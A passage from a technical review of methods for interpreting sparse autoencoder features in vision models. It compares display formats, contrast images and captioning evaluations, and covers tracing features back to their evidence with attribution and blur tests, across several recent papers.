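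For one of Gu and colleagues' bird features, the high- and low-activating photographs suggest pale tail feathers, but they would also fit the pose of the tail, its prominence or a bird in flight. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the tail in the reconstructed image turned a brighter white, which supports the colour interpretation.

The rebuilt pictures are not always reliable. When Gu and colleagues ran them back through the encoder and the SAE, the feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of edits, where a random change would be right about half the time. A researcher should therefore look for the same visual change across several photographs before trusting it. For example, Gu and colleagues show three photographs in which strengthening one ImageNet feature added green herbs.

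The decoders Gu and colleagues used may be particularly weak on fine detail. They are labelled "k1", which in Singh and colleagues' notation means that the decoder receives only the last encoder layer. Singh and colleagues found that decoders produce much better pictures when they receive the sum of several late layers instead.

### Contour against overlay

Gu and colleagues also compared their blue-to-red overlay with a coloured contour around the most active patches as ways of marking the active region in the top-activating images. They used 200 NABirds features from DINOv3, or 1,000 pairs. The table gives the evaluator's accuracy in per cent.

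| Display | Top images | Top images and edited reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Contour | 67.0 | 70.5 |
| Overlay | 70.6 | 72.1 |

They suggest that the overlay does better because it separates high-activation regions from low-activation ones more clearly, especially when many patches are highly active. That is plausible, since a contour around most of a bird gives little indication of which part matters.

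The lead is only 36 pairs in 1,000 without the reconstructions, though, and 16 with them. The same condition, top images with overlays, scored 63.4% in another experiment on 200 NABirds features and 66.3% on the full 1,000. The choice of features can evidently change the score by more than the choice between a contour and an overlay. The comparison within one experiment is more reliable than that spread suggests if both displays used the same features, but it is still a single sample.

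The test also leaves out the cases where an overlay is weakest. Gu and colleagues excluded every feature with more than 20% of its activation on the background, which they identified from boxes drawn around the bird, car or other object. Ferrando and colleagues found that heatmaps can lead to a description of an animal when the feature responds to its background. Because of the exclusion, that error can hardly lower the overlay's score here. Gu and colleagues did not compare either display with masks or crops, so their result does not show that an overlay works better than masks or crops.

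### Low-activating photographs helped more than edited ones

The main experiment compared five kinds of evidence. One was a single-sentence description that GPT-5.6-Terra wrote from the top images. The other four consisted of pictures that the evaluator received directly. These are the accuracies for DINOv3, in per cent.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
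| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edited reconstructions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and low-activating images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

On NABirds, the top images with overlays took the evaluator only about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Adding edited reconstructions raised the score by 1.9 points, while adding ordinary photographs that barely activate the feature raised it by 6.7. These photographs also need no decoder or editing, so they are the better first addition for a researcher with limited time.

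Gu and colleagues emphasize the reconstructions instead, arguing that low-activating images cannot directly separate features that occur together. The invented example supports this argument, because a plain-breasted bird activates neither the presence feature nor the density feature, so adding it to the evidence rules out neither explanation. Adding reconstructions to the low-activating images helped in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder.

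The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where reconstructions lowered the score from 76.9% to 76.2%. Without low-activating images, the drop was larger, from 74.7% to 71.4%. Gu and colleagues say that ImageNet's coarser categories make the right photograph easier to pick. This explains why reconstructions would add little, but not why they lowered the score. The SAE reproduced DINOv3's vectors less accurately on ImageNet than on the other three datasets, so its feature directions may be less clean, which could have caused the drop. With SigLIP 2, reconstructions helped slightly on ImageNet.

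Two details of the set-up complicate the comparison. The evaluator had to tell a high-activating photograph from a low-activating one, so evidence that contrasts such photographs resembles the test itself. The published prompt for top and low-activating images also mentions no overlay, although the paper says elsewhere that the top images came with one. If the overlay was missing, the contrast added 6.7 points without showing where the feature fired, and part of the final gain from reconstructions may be due to the overlay, which returned with them.

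### Choosing photographs that differ in the right way

The middle row of the invented table describes a good contrast image, one that closely resembles the top images but activates the feature weakly. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) searches for such images directly. For each top-activating image, it finds the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, among those that activate the unit less than its average activation. The captioner receives a grid of nine top images and a grid of their nine counterparts, and names concepts that appear in the first but not the second, whereas FALCON used contrast images only to delete words from a finished list.

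Bouanani and colleagues tested the prompt on 200 SAE features from a CLIP model, asking for three labels per feature. Of the 600 labels, 390 were distinct with top images alone and 529 with contrast images added. Adding contrast images also made the labels better at predicting the features' responses to other images for all but one captioner, by over 18% for the largest captioner. This test used whole images with no mask or overlay.

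Contrast images sometimes corrected errors that would normally require a region display to prevent. For one feature, nearly all the top images showed a spider on a web, and methods that used only those images chose labels such as "spider". Adding contrast images of spiders and insects without webs changed the label to "spider web". One of the strongest images showed a web with no spider, which supports the new label.

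Bouanani and colleagues also applied the method to a model trained on photographs of skin lesions, where some labels for one feature changed roughly from presence to density. From the top images alone, every method they compared labelled the feature "hair shafts present". After GPT-5.2 also received contrast images and proposed new labels, two of the methods chose "dense scalp hairs".

Contrast can go too far. Besides using contrast images in the prompt, Bouanani and colleagues subtract them when they choose the final label. If x is the CLIP vector of a top image and y the vector of its counterpart, both of length 1, they compute

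v = x − γ (x · y) y

and pick the label that best matches the weighted sum of these vectors. Here γ sets how much of the shared content to remove. For one feature whose top images showed elephants, the counterparts were other animals in similar habitats. Full subtraction (γ = 1) removed so much of what makes an elephant an animal that the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5 it chose "African elephant".

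On the skin images, the top images and their counterparts had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector with 28% of its original length, since √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28. Very similar contrast images are the most informative for a captioner, but the subtraction becomes fragile when they are that close. The search also uses CLIP to measure similarity, and CLIP embeddings may not capture the fine differences between two birds that the feature depends on. In a small or specialised collection, a suitable counterpart may not exist.

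### Scores that barely moved

Gu and colleagues then wrote text descriptions from each kind of picture evidence and scored them with the CLIP and IoU measures that Zhang and colleagues, among others, had used. In a separate experiment, they compared the evaluator's accuracy when given such descriptions with its accuracy when given the pictures themselves. Both experiments used 200 NABirds features from DINOv3.

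| Evidence | CLIP score | IoU score | Accuracy from text (%) | Accuracy from pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 0.204 | 0.240 | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 0.202 | 0.234 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Top and low-activating images | 0.202 | 0.248 | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| All three | 0.202 | 0.232 | 67.1 | 72.9 |

The CLIP score stayed almost constant while accuracy from text rose by more than four points. The IoU score varied a little, but it was lowest for the evidence with all three kinds of picture. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the models used to compute the scores, which recognise general objects well but are unreliable on fine attributes of birds.

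Better segmentation models would not fully fix the IoU score's limitation. In a photograph of a closely barred bird, even a perfect model would outline the same region for "barred breast" and "closely barred breast". The score uses only the images that activate the feature most, so both descriptions would get the same score. IoU can reveal that a description names the wrong part of the bird, but not that it names the wrong property of the right part.

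Accuracy was higher with pictures than with the text made from them in every row, and the gap grew from 0.5 to 5.8 points as more evidence was added. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that one concise sentence, which is all their prompt allowed, can hold only so much information, but they did not try longer descriptions. With pictures, the evaluator can also choose whichever test photograph looks more like the examples without working out what the feature means. The text column is therefore the fairer guide for describing units in words. In that column, adding low-activating images raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and adding reconstructions gave no further gain.

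*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the monkey visual system, turns each image into a detailed caption, then has Gemini 3.0 Pro compare the captions of a neuron's 15 most and 15 least activating images. It argues that language models compare many texts well, whereas vision-language models have difficulty comparing many images at once. That may be right for 30 images, but the method could miss fine-grained features because the captions are written before the comparison. If a caption mentions "barred feathers" but omits how close together the bars are, the language model cannot recover the difference.

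### Red boxes on insects

Biologists can use descriptions this detailed. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to generate about 80,000 descriptions of physical traits for 19,000 photographs from BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect and other arthropod specimens. They trained the SAE on DINOv2 and kept features that fired at a higher rate in a species than in its genus as a whole, assuming that such features mark the species' distinctive traits.

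The program converts the active patches into red boxes and draws them on the whole photograph. The captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives three of these photographs, all of the same species. It is prompted to decide whether each box contains a body part or only background, then to describe the part's shape, size, colour, texture and markings, and finally to list the traits that all three photographs share.

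Three experts who co-wrote the paper rated samples of 30 descriptions from 1 to 5. Descriptions from three plain photographs averaged 3.15, and those from three photographs with boxes averaged 3.91. The plain photographs also came with a different prompt, which asked about every visible body part. For one spider, the captioner listed the head, thorax, abdomen and legs when it had no boxes, but wrote "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented" when it did.

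The rating measures whether a description fits what is in the box. It cannot show whether the feature responds to thinness, length, colour or segmentation, because the box looks the same in each case. Pahuja and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may cover several traits that occur together, such as "elongated" and "thin". Their paper also gives the same sentence about legs for a second spider species from a different genus. The two species may share the trait, but a sentence that would fit many spiders does little to distinguish either one.

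A further experiment suggests that the trait descriptions added little. Pahuja and colleagues retrained BioCLIP, a vision-language model for living things, on the photographs and tested how accurately it named species in field photographs of insects. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 39.9% when the captions included the trait descriptions, and to 39.6% when they gave only the species names.

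## When the active region is not the cause: tracing a feature back to its evidence

All the displays described so far rest on the assumption that the patches where a feature fires contain whatever it responds to. This can be false in the deep layers of a vision transformer, because attention has mixed information between the patches many times. The token for a bare patch of floor may carry information about an object across the room, so an SAE feature that represents the object can be active on the floor.

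Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found features whose active region was not their cause in a CLIP image encoder with 24 layers (ViT-L/14). They trained an SAE on each layer, using 500 million patches from ImageNet photographs. Most features fired where expected, as when a "human face" feature fired on faces, but some fired on patches scattered across the image. In one photograph, a feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but the evidence for it was spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

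### Dividing an activation among the patches that produced it

Han and colleagues locate the evidence by computing the feature's *effective receptive field*, which scores each input patch by how much it contributed to the feature's activation in that image. Unlike an ordinary receptive field, which in a transformer is the whole image, an effective receptive field changes from image to image and may cover only a small area.

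The calculation runs backwards through the network. It starts with the feature's activation at one token and divides it among the values in the layer below that produced it. It then divides each portion among the values one layer further down, and continues until it reaches the input patches. At every layer, the portions add up to the original activation.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, an extension by the same three researchers, give a rule for the shares that is easy to work by hand. If the vector v at one position is the sum of contributions c_i from positions i in the layer below, the share of position i is

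share_i = (c_i · v) / (v · v)

The shares add up to 1 because the contributions add up to v. A contribution that points the same way as v gets a large share, and one that points the opposite way gets a negative share.

Suppose the floor token has the vector v = (4, 2), so that v · v = 20, and three positions contributed to it.

| Source | Contribution | Product with v | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills | (3, 1) | 14 | 0.70 |
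| Face | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.20 |
| Floor itself | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.10 |

The next step divides the pills' 0.70 among the positions that produced their token. If nine tenths came from the pill patches themselves, this route adds 0.63 to the patches' score, and any other routes back to them add more.

Kim and colleagues use this rule for convolutional networks. For transformers, both papers use AttnLRP, an existing method that also preserves the total but has its own rules for attention layers and divides each channel of a vector separately. Each patch therefore gets one score per channel, and Kim and colleagues combine these into a single score by taking their Euclidean norm.

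### What each display would have shown

The table gives three of the features and the captions they would probably have received. The captions are guesses, since neither paper gave these displays to a captioner.

| Feature | Where it fires most | Where the evidence lies | Likely caption from a mask or crop | Likely caption from an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Despair" | Background floor | Spilled pills | "Floor" | "The floor of a room" |
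| "Three" (layer 22) | Seemingly arbitrary patches | Three round objects; two dogs and a person; the digit 3 on a ball | Nothing in common | "Various everyday scenes" |
| "Knight Armor" (layer 20) | Patches in scenes with knights | The metal surfaces and structure of the armour | "Medieval scene" | "Knights" |

For features like these, masks harm descriptions more than overlays do. In the comparison by Ferrando and colleagues, masks greatly reduced context bias because they hid the bird and left the branches. For "Despair", a mask would hide the pills and leave the floor, so no captioner could identify the pills. An overlay keeps the pills visible, although a captioner that follows the colours will ignore the pills.

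Replacing the activation map with the effective receptive field would fix "Despair" and "Knight Armor", but "Three" also depends on how the region is displayed. A mask that keeps both dogs and the person shows three things, while cropping to the largest connected region, as Kwon and colleagues do, would show one dog and lead to the caption "dog".

A feature that fires only on the summary token has an empty activation map, because that token belongs to no patch. Kim and colleagues traced one such feature, "Green Image", back to green regions all over the picture. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports hundreds of features in the self-supervised model DINOv2 that fire only on register tokens, which also belong to no patch. Those features responded to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style.

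### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

Fel and colleagues also found features whose location is systematically misleading. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and ranked them by how much each contributed to recognising ImageNet classes. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the top three included what they call an "Elsewhere" feature. It fires over much of the picture but not on the animal, and it stops firing when they remove the animal.

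If a feature fires around a rabbit but not on it, a mask made from that feature would show grass with a rabbit-shaped hole, provided the hole were sharp enough to recognise. The natural caption would be "grass", but the better description is "the surroundings of a rabbit". Fel and colleagues point out that these features break an unspoken assumption behind heatmaps, that a feature is about the token where it fires.

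"Elsewhere" features complicate the usual account of context bias. Ferrando and colleagues counted it as an error when a captioner described a background feature as an animal. But for an "Elsewhere" feature, a captioner that wrote "rabbit" from an overlay would be closer to the truth than one that wrote "grass" from a mask. Their features came from other image encoders, so nobody knows how many of the 125 errors they counted with heatmaps involved "Elsewhere" features.

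### Patches ranked by activation and by traced evidence

To test whether the effective receptive field finds the real evidence for a feature, Han and colleagues ran an insertion test. They pasted patches from the original image into a blank one, one at a time, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. They inserted the patches in order of either activation or attribution score, highest first, and computed the attribution scores with AttnLRP or one of three alternatives (integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients).

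Across the layers, patches ranked by attribution restored the activation much faster than patches ranked by activation, and AttnLRP did best of the four methods. Ranking by attribution gave a modest gain even for features that fire in the right place. Han and colleagues plot the curves but don't state the size of the gap, so it is hard to judge how much a researcher would gain from the extra computation.

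The test also favours attribution somewhat. Attribution scores divide up the same activation that the test is meant to restore, whereas a map of where a feature fires isn't meant to rank causes. A mostly blank image is also unlike the encoder's training images, so the feature may behave differently on it. The 2026 paper is more careful, describing the test as a proxy for whether the patches are sufficient and stating in its conclusion that it does not formally identify causes. It also changes the method's name from "Causal Feature Explanation" to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation", keeping the acronym.

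Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand to find the layers where the mismatch occurs. They flagged features whose most active patches did not match the effective receptive field. They found few before layer 9, all of which fired only on the summary token. The share of flagged features rose sharply in the higher layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

A count of 14 in 100 features is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 22%. The first 100 features may also be unrepresentative, because Han and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, which train the earliest features to reconstruct the input on their own. This tends to make those features broad. "Three" and "Knight Armor" are features 14 and 69 in their layers. The researchers also acknowledge that judging whether two maps agree is subjective.

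The trend still affects how to interpret the earlier comparisons of displays. Gu and colleagues took their bird features from the second-to-last layer, where mismatches are probably most common, but they discarded features that fired mainly on the background, which would have removed features like "Despair" along with genuine background features. Ferrando and colleagues mostly used middle layers, where the problem is probably smaller.

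### Background patches that hold information about the whole image

Researchers studying vision transformers already had a reason to distrust activations in the background. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues reported that large models use high-norm tokens, the same kind that Varma and colleagues captioned, to store information about the whole image. They proposed register tokens as another place to store it.

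In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more models. They defined high-norm tokens as the 2% with the longest vectors, then trained linear models to predict, from a single token, its position in the image, the pixels of its patch and the class of the whole image.

| Model | Position, normal (%) | Position, high-norm (%) | Pixel error, normal | Pixel error, high-norm | Image class, normal (%) | Image class, high-norm (%) |
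|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5 | 7.6 | 337 | 926 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8 | 8.2 | 573 | 984 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT3, medium | 7.5 | 7.1 | 801 | 1,506 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1 | 19.2 | 383 | 522 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

In the giant DINOv2, a high-norm token holds little information about its own patch but predicts the image's class much better than a normal token does. An SAE feature that fires on such a token could therefore represent "church" while its activation map highlights the sky. The position results are less clear for the other models. In OpenCLIP, position predictions from high-norm tokens were exactly right slightly more often than those from normal tokens, but they were further off on average.

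Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in small versions of DeiT3 and OpenCLIP, contrary to what Darcet and colleagues had suggested, which was that only large models have them. They did not find them in the small DINOv2. This weakens the evidence from the captions that Varma and colleagues obtained for "outlier" tokens, which they took from that model. The pattern was different again in Swin and PVT, two transformers that process the image at several resolutions. The position of PVT's high-norm tokens could be predicted perfectly from the tokens themselves, but they were worse than normal tokens for identifying the image's class.

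Registers cleaned up the attention maps of the giant DINOv2, but the cause of the high-norm tokens is still unknown. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) argues that these tokens are not the root of the problem. Training only on labels or captions for whole images does not require a model to keep an object's information on the object, so the model can spread it over the background. Registers reduced the number of high-norm tokens without removing this tendency, but restricting attention between distant patches reduced it. The "Elsewhere" features fit this account, since the DINOv2 model in which Fel and colleagues found them has registers. Registers therefore do not guarantee that a model's activation maps are trustworthy.

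### Most features still fire in the right place

Even in the worst layer, Han and colleagues found no mismatch for about 86% of the features they checked. Other work also suggests that much of the information in a patch token is local. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, measured how strongly each pixel affects the final token of the central patch, averaged over many images. Most of the influence came from the central patch itself, and the little that came from other patches came more from nearby ones than distant ones.

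Such an average cannot rule out features like "Despair". The central patch is in the same place in every image, so its influence adds up, while distant evidence is in a different place each time and spreads thinly over the whole map. The measurement also averages over all the token's channels, which would hide a minority of features with distant causes.

*SALVE* (2025) used a gradient-based method to trace SAE features in a vision transformer back to the image. The maps for two features highlighted a church building and a springer spaniel, as expected. These are only two examples, but they suggest that for many features tied to an object, the traced evidence matches the obvious interpretation. Tracing every feature may therefore be wasted effort, since each trace takes a forward and a backward pass.

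Different attribution methods give different maps for the same activation, as the four in the insertion test did. The result can also depend on how a patch's list of scores is reduced to a single number. Kim and colleagues give the example of one patch with scores (1, −1) and another with (0.4, 0.4). Adding the scores gives 0 and 0.8, so the second patch ranks first. Adding their absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, so the first patch ranks first. They use this example to argue for their own rule, but their transformer results use the Euclidean length of the list, which gives 1.41 and 0.57 and so ranks the patches in the same order as absolute values. Euclidean length also ignores signs, so a patch that suppresses the feature can look like evidence for it.

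Dividing a feature's activation into shares also cannot show that the feature needs two things together. Han and colleagues write that "Despair" fires only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. If the pills and the face each get half of the activation, the map looks the same as it would for a feature that responds to either one at half strength. Removing one and measuring the feature again distinguishes the two cases.

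### Accepting a region only if removing it silences the unit

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, use removal as the test of a region. They study the units that feed a classifier's final layer, each of which gives one number per image. A unit counts as "on" for a class if its activation passes a threshold. The threshold is the lowest activation the unit had in any training image of that class where it was one of the few units needed to reproduce the model's prediction. (For units that work through negative activations, the rule is reversed.)

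For each unit that is on and helps to explain the prediction, the search has four steps:

1. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the unit and draws boxes around the areas above 60% of the peak.
2. It blurs the inside of the boxes heavily and runs the picture through the model again.
3. If the unit is still on, it lowers the cut-off by five percentage points and tries again, down to 10%.
4. If every cut-off fails, it repeats the search with a different heatmap method, Score-CAM.

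The first set of boxes that switches the unit off becomes its region. If no set does, the unit gets no region for that image, which is better than making a captioner describe an arbitrary one.

On 100 ImageNet photographs per model, the search found a region in 274 of 276 cases for a vision transformer and 116 of 129 for a ResNet-50. As a control, Geng and colleagues blurred rectangles of about the same area in random places, and this succeeded in 105 of the 129 ResNet cases. The accepted regions were also large, with a median of 46.3% of the picture for the ResNet and 24.0% for the transformer, compared with 60.7% and 27.9% for the random rectangles. Blurring half of a photograph will switch off most units wherever the blur falls, so passing the test is weak evidence that the unit responds to that region in particular.

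If the threshold is 2.0, a unit with an activation of 2.1 falls below it after a 5% drop, which almost any blur could cause, while a unit at 6.0 has to lose two thirds of its activation. Measuring the size of the drop would be more informative than recording whether the unit fell below the threshold.

Geng and colleagues then use a segmentation model to highlight only the foreground inside the accepted boxes. They do not test the highlighted part separately, because the unit may depend on context that the segmentation removes. The full boxes are therefore the safer input for a captioner.

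### Blurring the active patch and a random one

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the drop. Sharma trained an SAE on the last 7 by 7 layer of a convolutional network that recognises aircraft, and chose eight features that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature's 50 most active patches, Sharma blurred either the active patch or a random one in the same image, then repeated this with 3 by 3 blocks of patches. The table gives averages over the eight features.

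| Blurred area | Drop in the feature's activation | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active patch | 0.310 | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Random patch | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Block around the active patch | 1.578 | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Block around a random patch | 0.286 | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Blurring the active patch reduced the feature's activation about nine times as much as blurring a random one, so for these features the activation map marks roughly the right place. But a random patch is a fairly weak control, because it may show sky or runway, where a blur changes little. A random patch on the aircraft would be a harder comparison. The gap also varied between features. For the one that responds to the windows of business jets, blurring the active patch lowered the activation by 0.132, and blurring a random patch lowered it by 0.070.

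The block around the active patch had five times the effect of the patch alone. A crop of only that patch would therefore leave out much of what drives these features, even in a convolutional network with no attention. A three-by-three block covers 18% of the picture, enough to include a neighbouring part. This may be why several features seemed to mix parts, such as landing gear with the nearby engine.

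Blurring a region removes everything in it, so the change in the prediction does not show what the feature itself contributes. When Sharma left the image unchanged and set the feature to zero at its most active position, the correct class's score fell by only 0.007. Setting the feature to zero everywhere lowered the score by 0.098 and changed no predictions. The relevant measure for describing the feature is the drop in its own activation.

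Both studies use blur, which can create pictures unlike any the model was trained on, so part of any drop may be a reaction to the blur. Sharma's random patches partly control for this because they are blurred too. Sharma also picked features whose active patches already looked like recognisable parts, so none of them is likely to behave like "Despair". The same test would reveal more about a feature whose patches make no sense. If blurring the floor barely changed the activation of "Despair" and blurring the pills nearly eliminated it, the researcher would know to show the captioner the pills.
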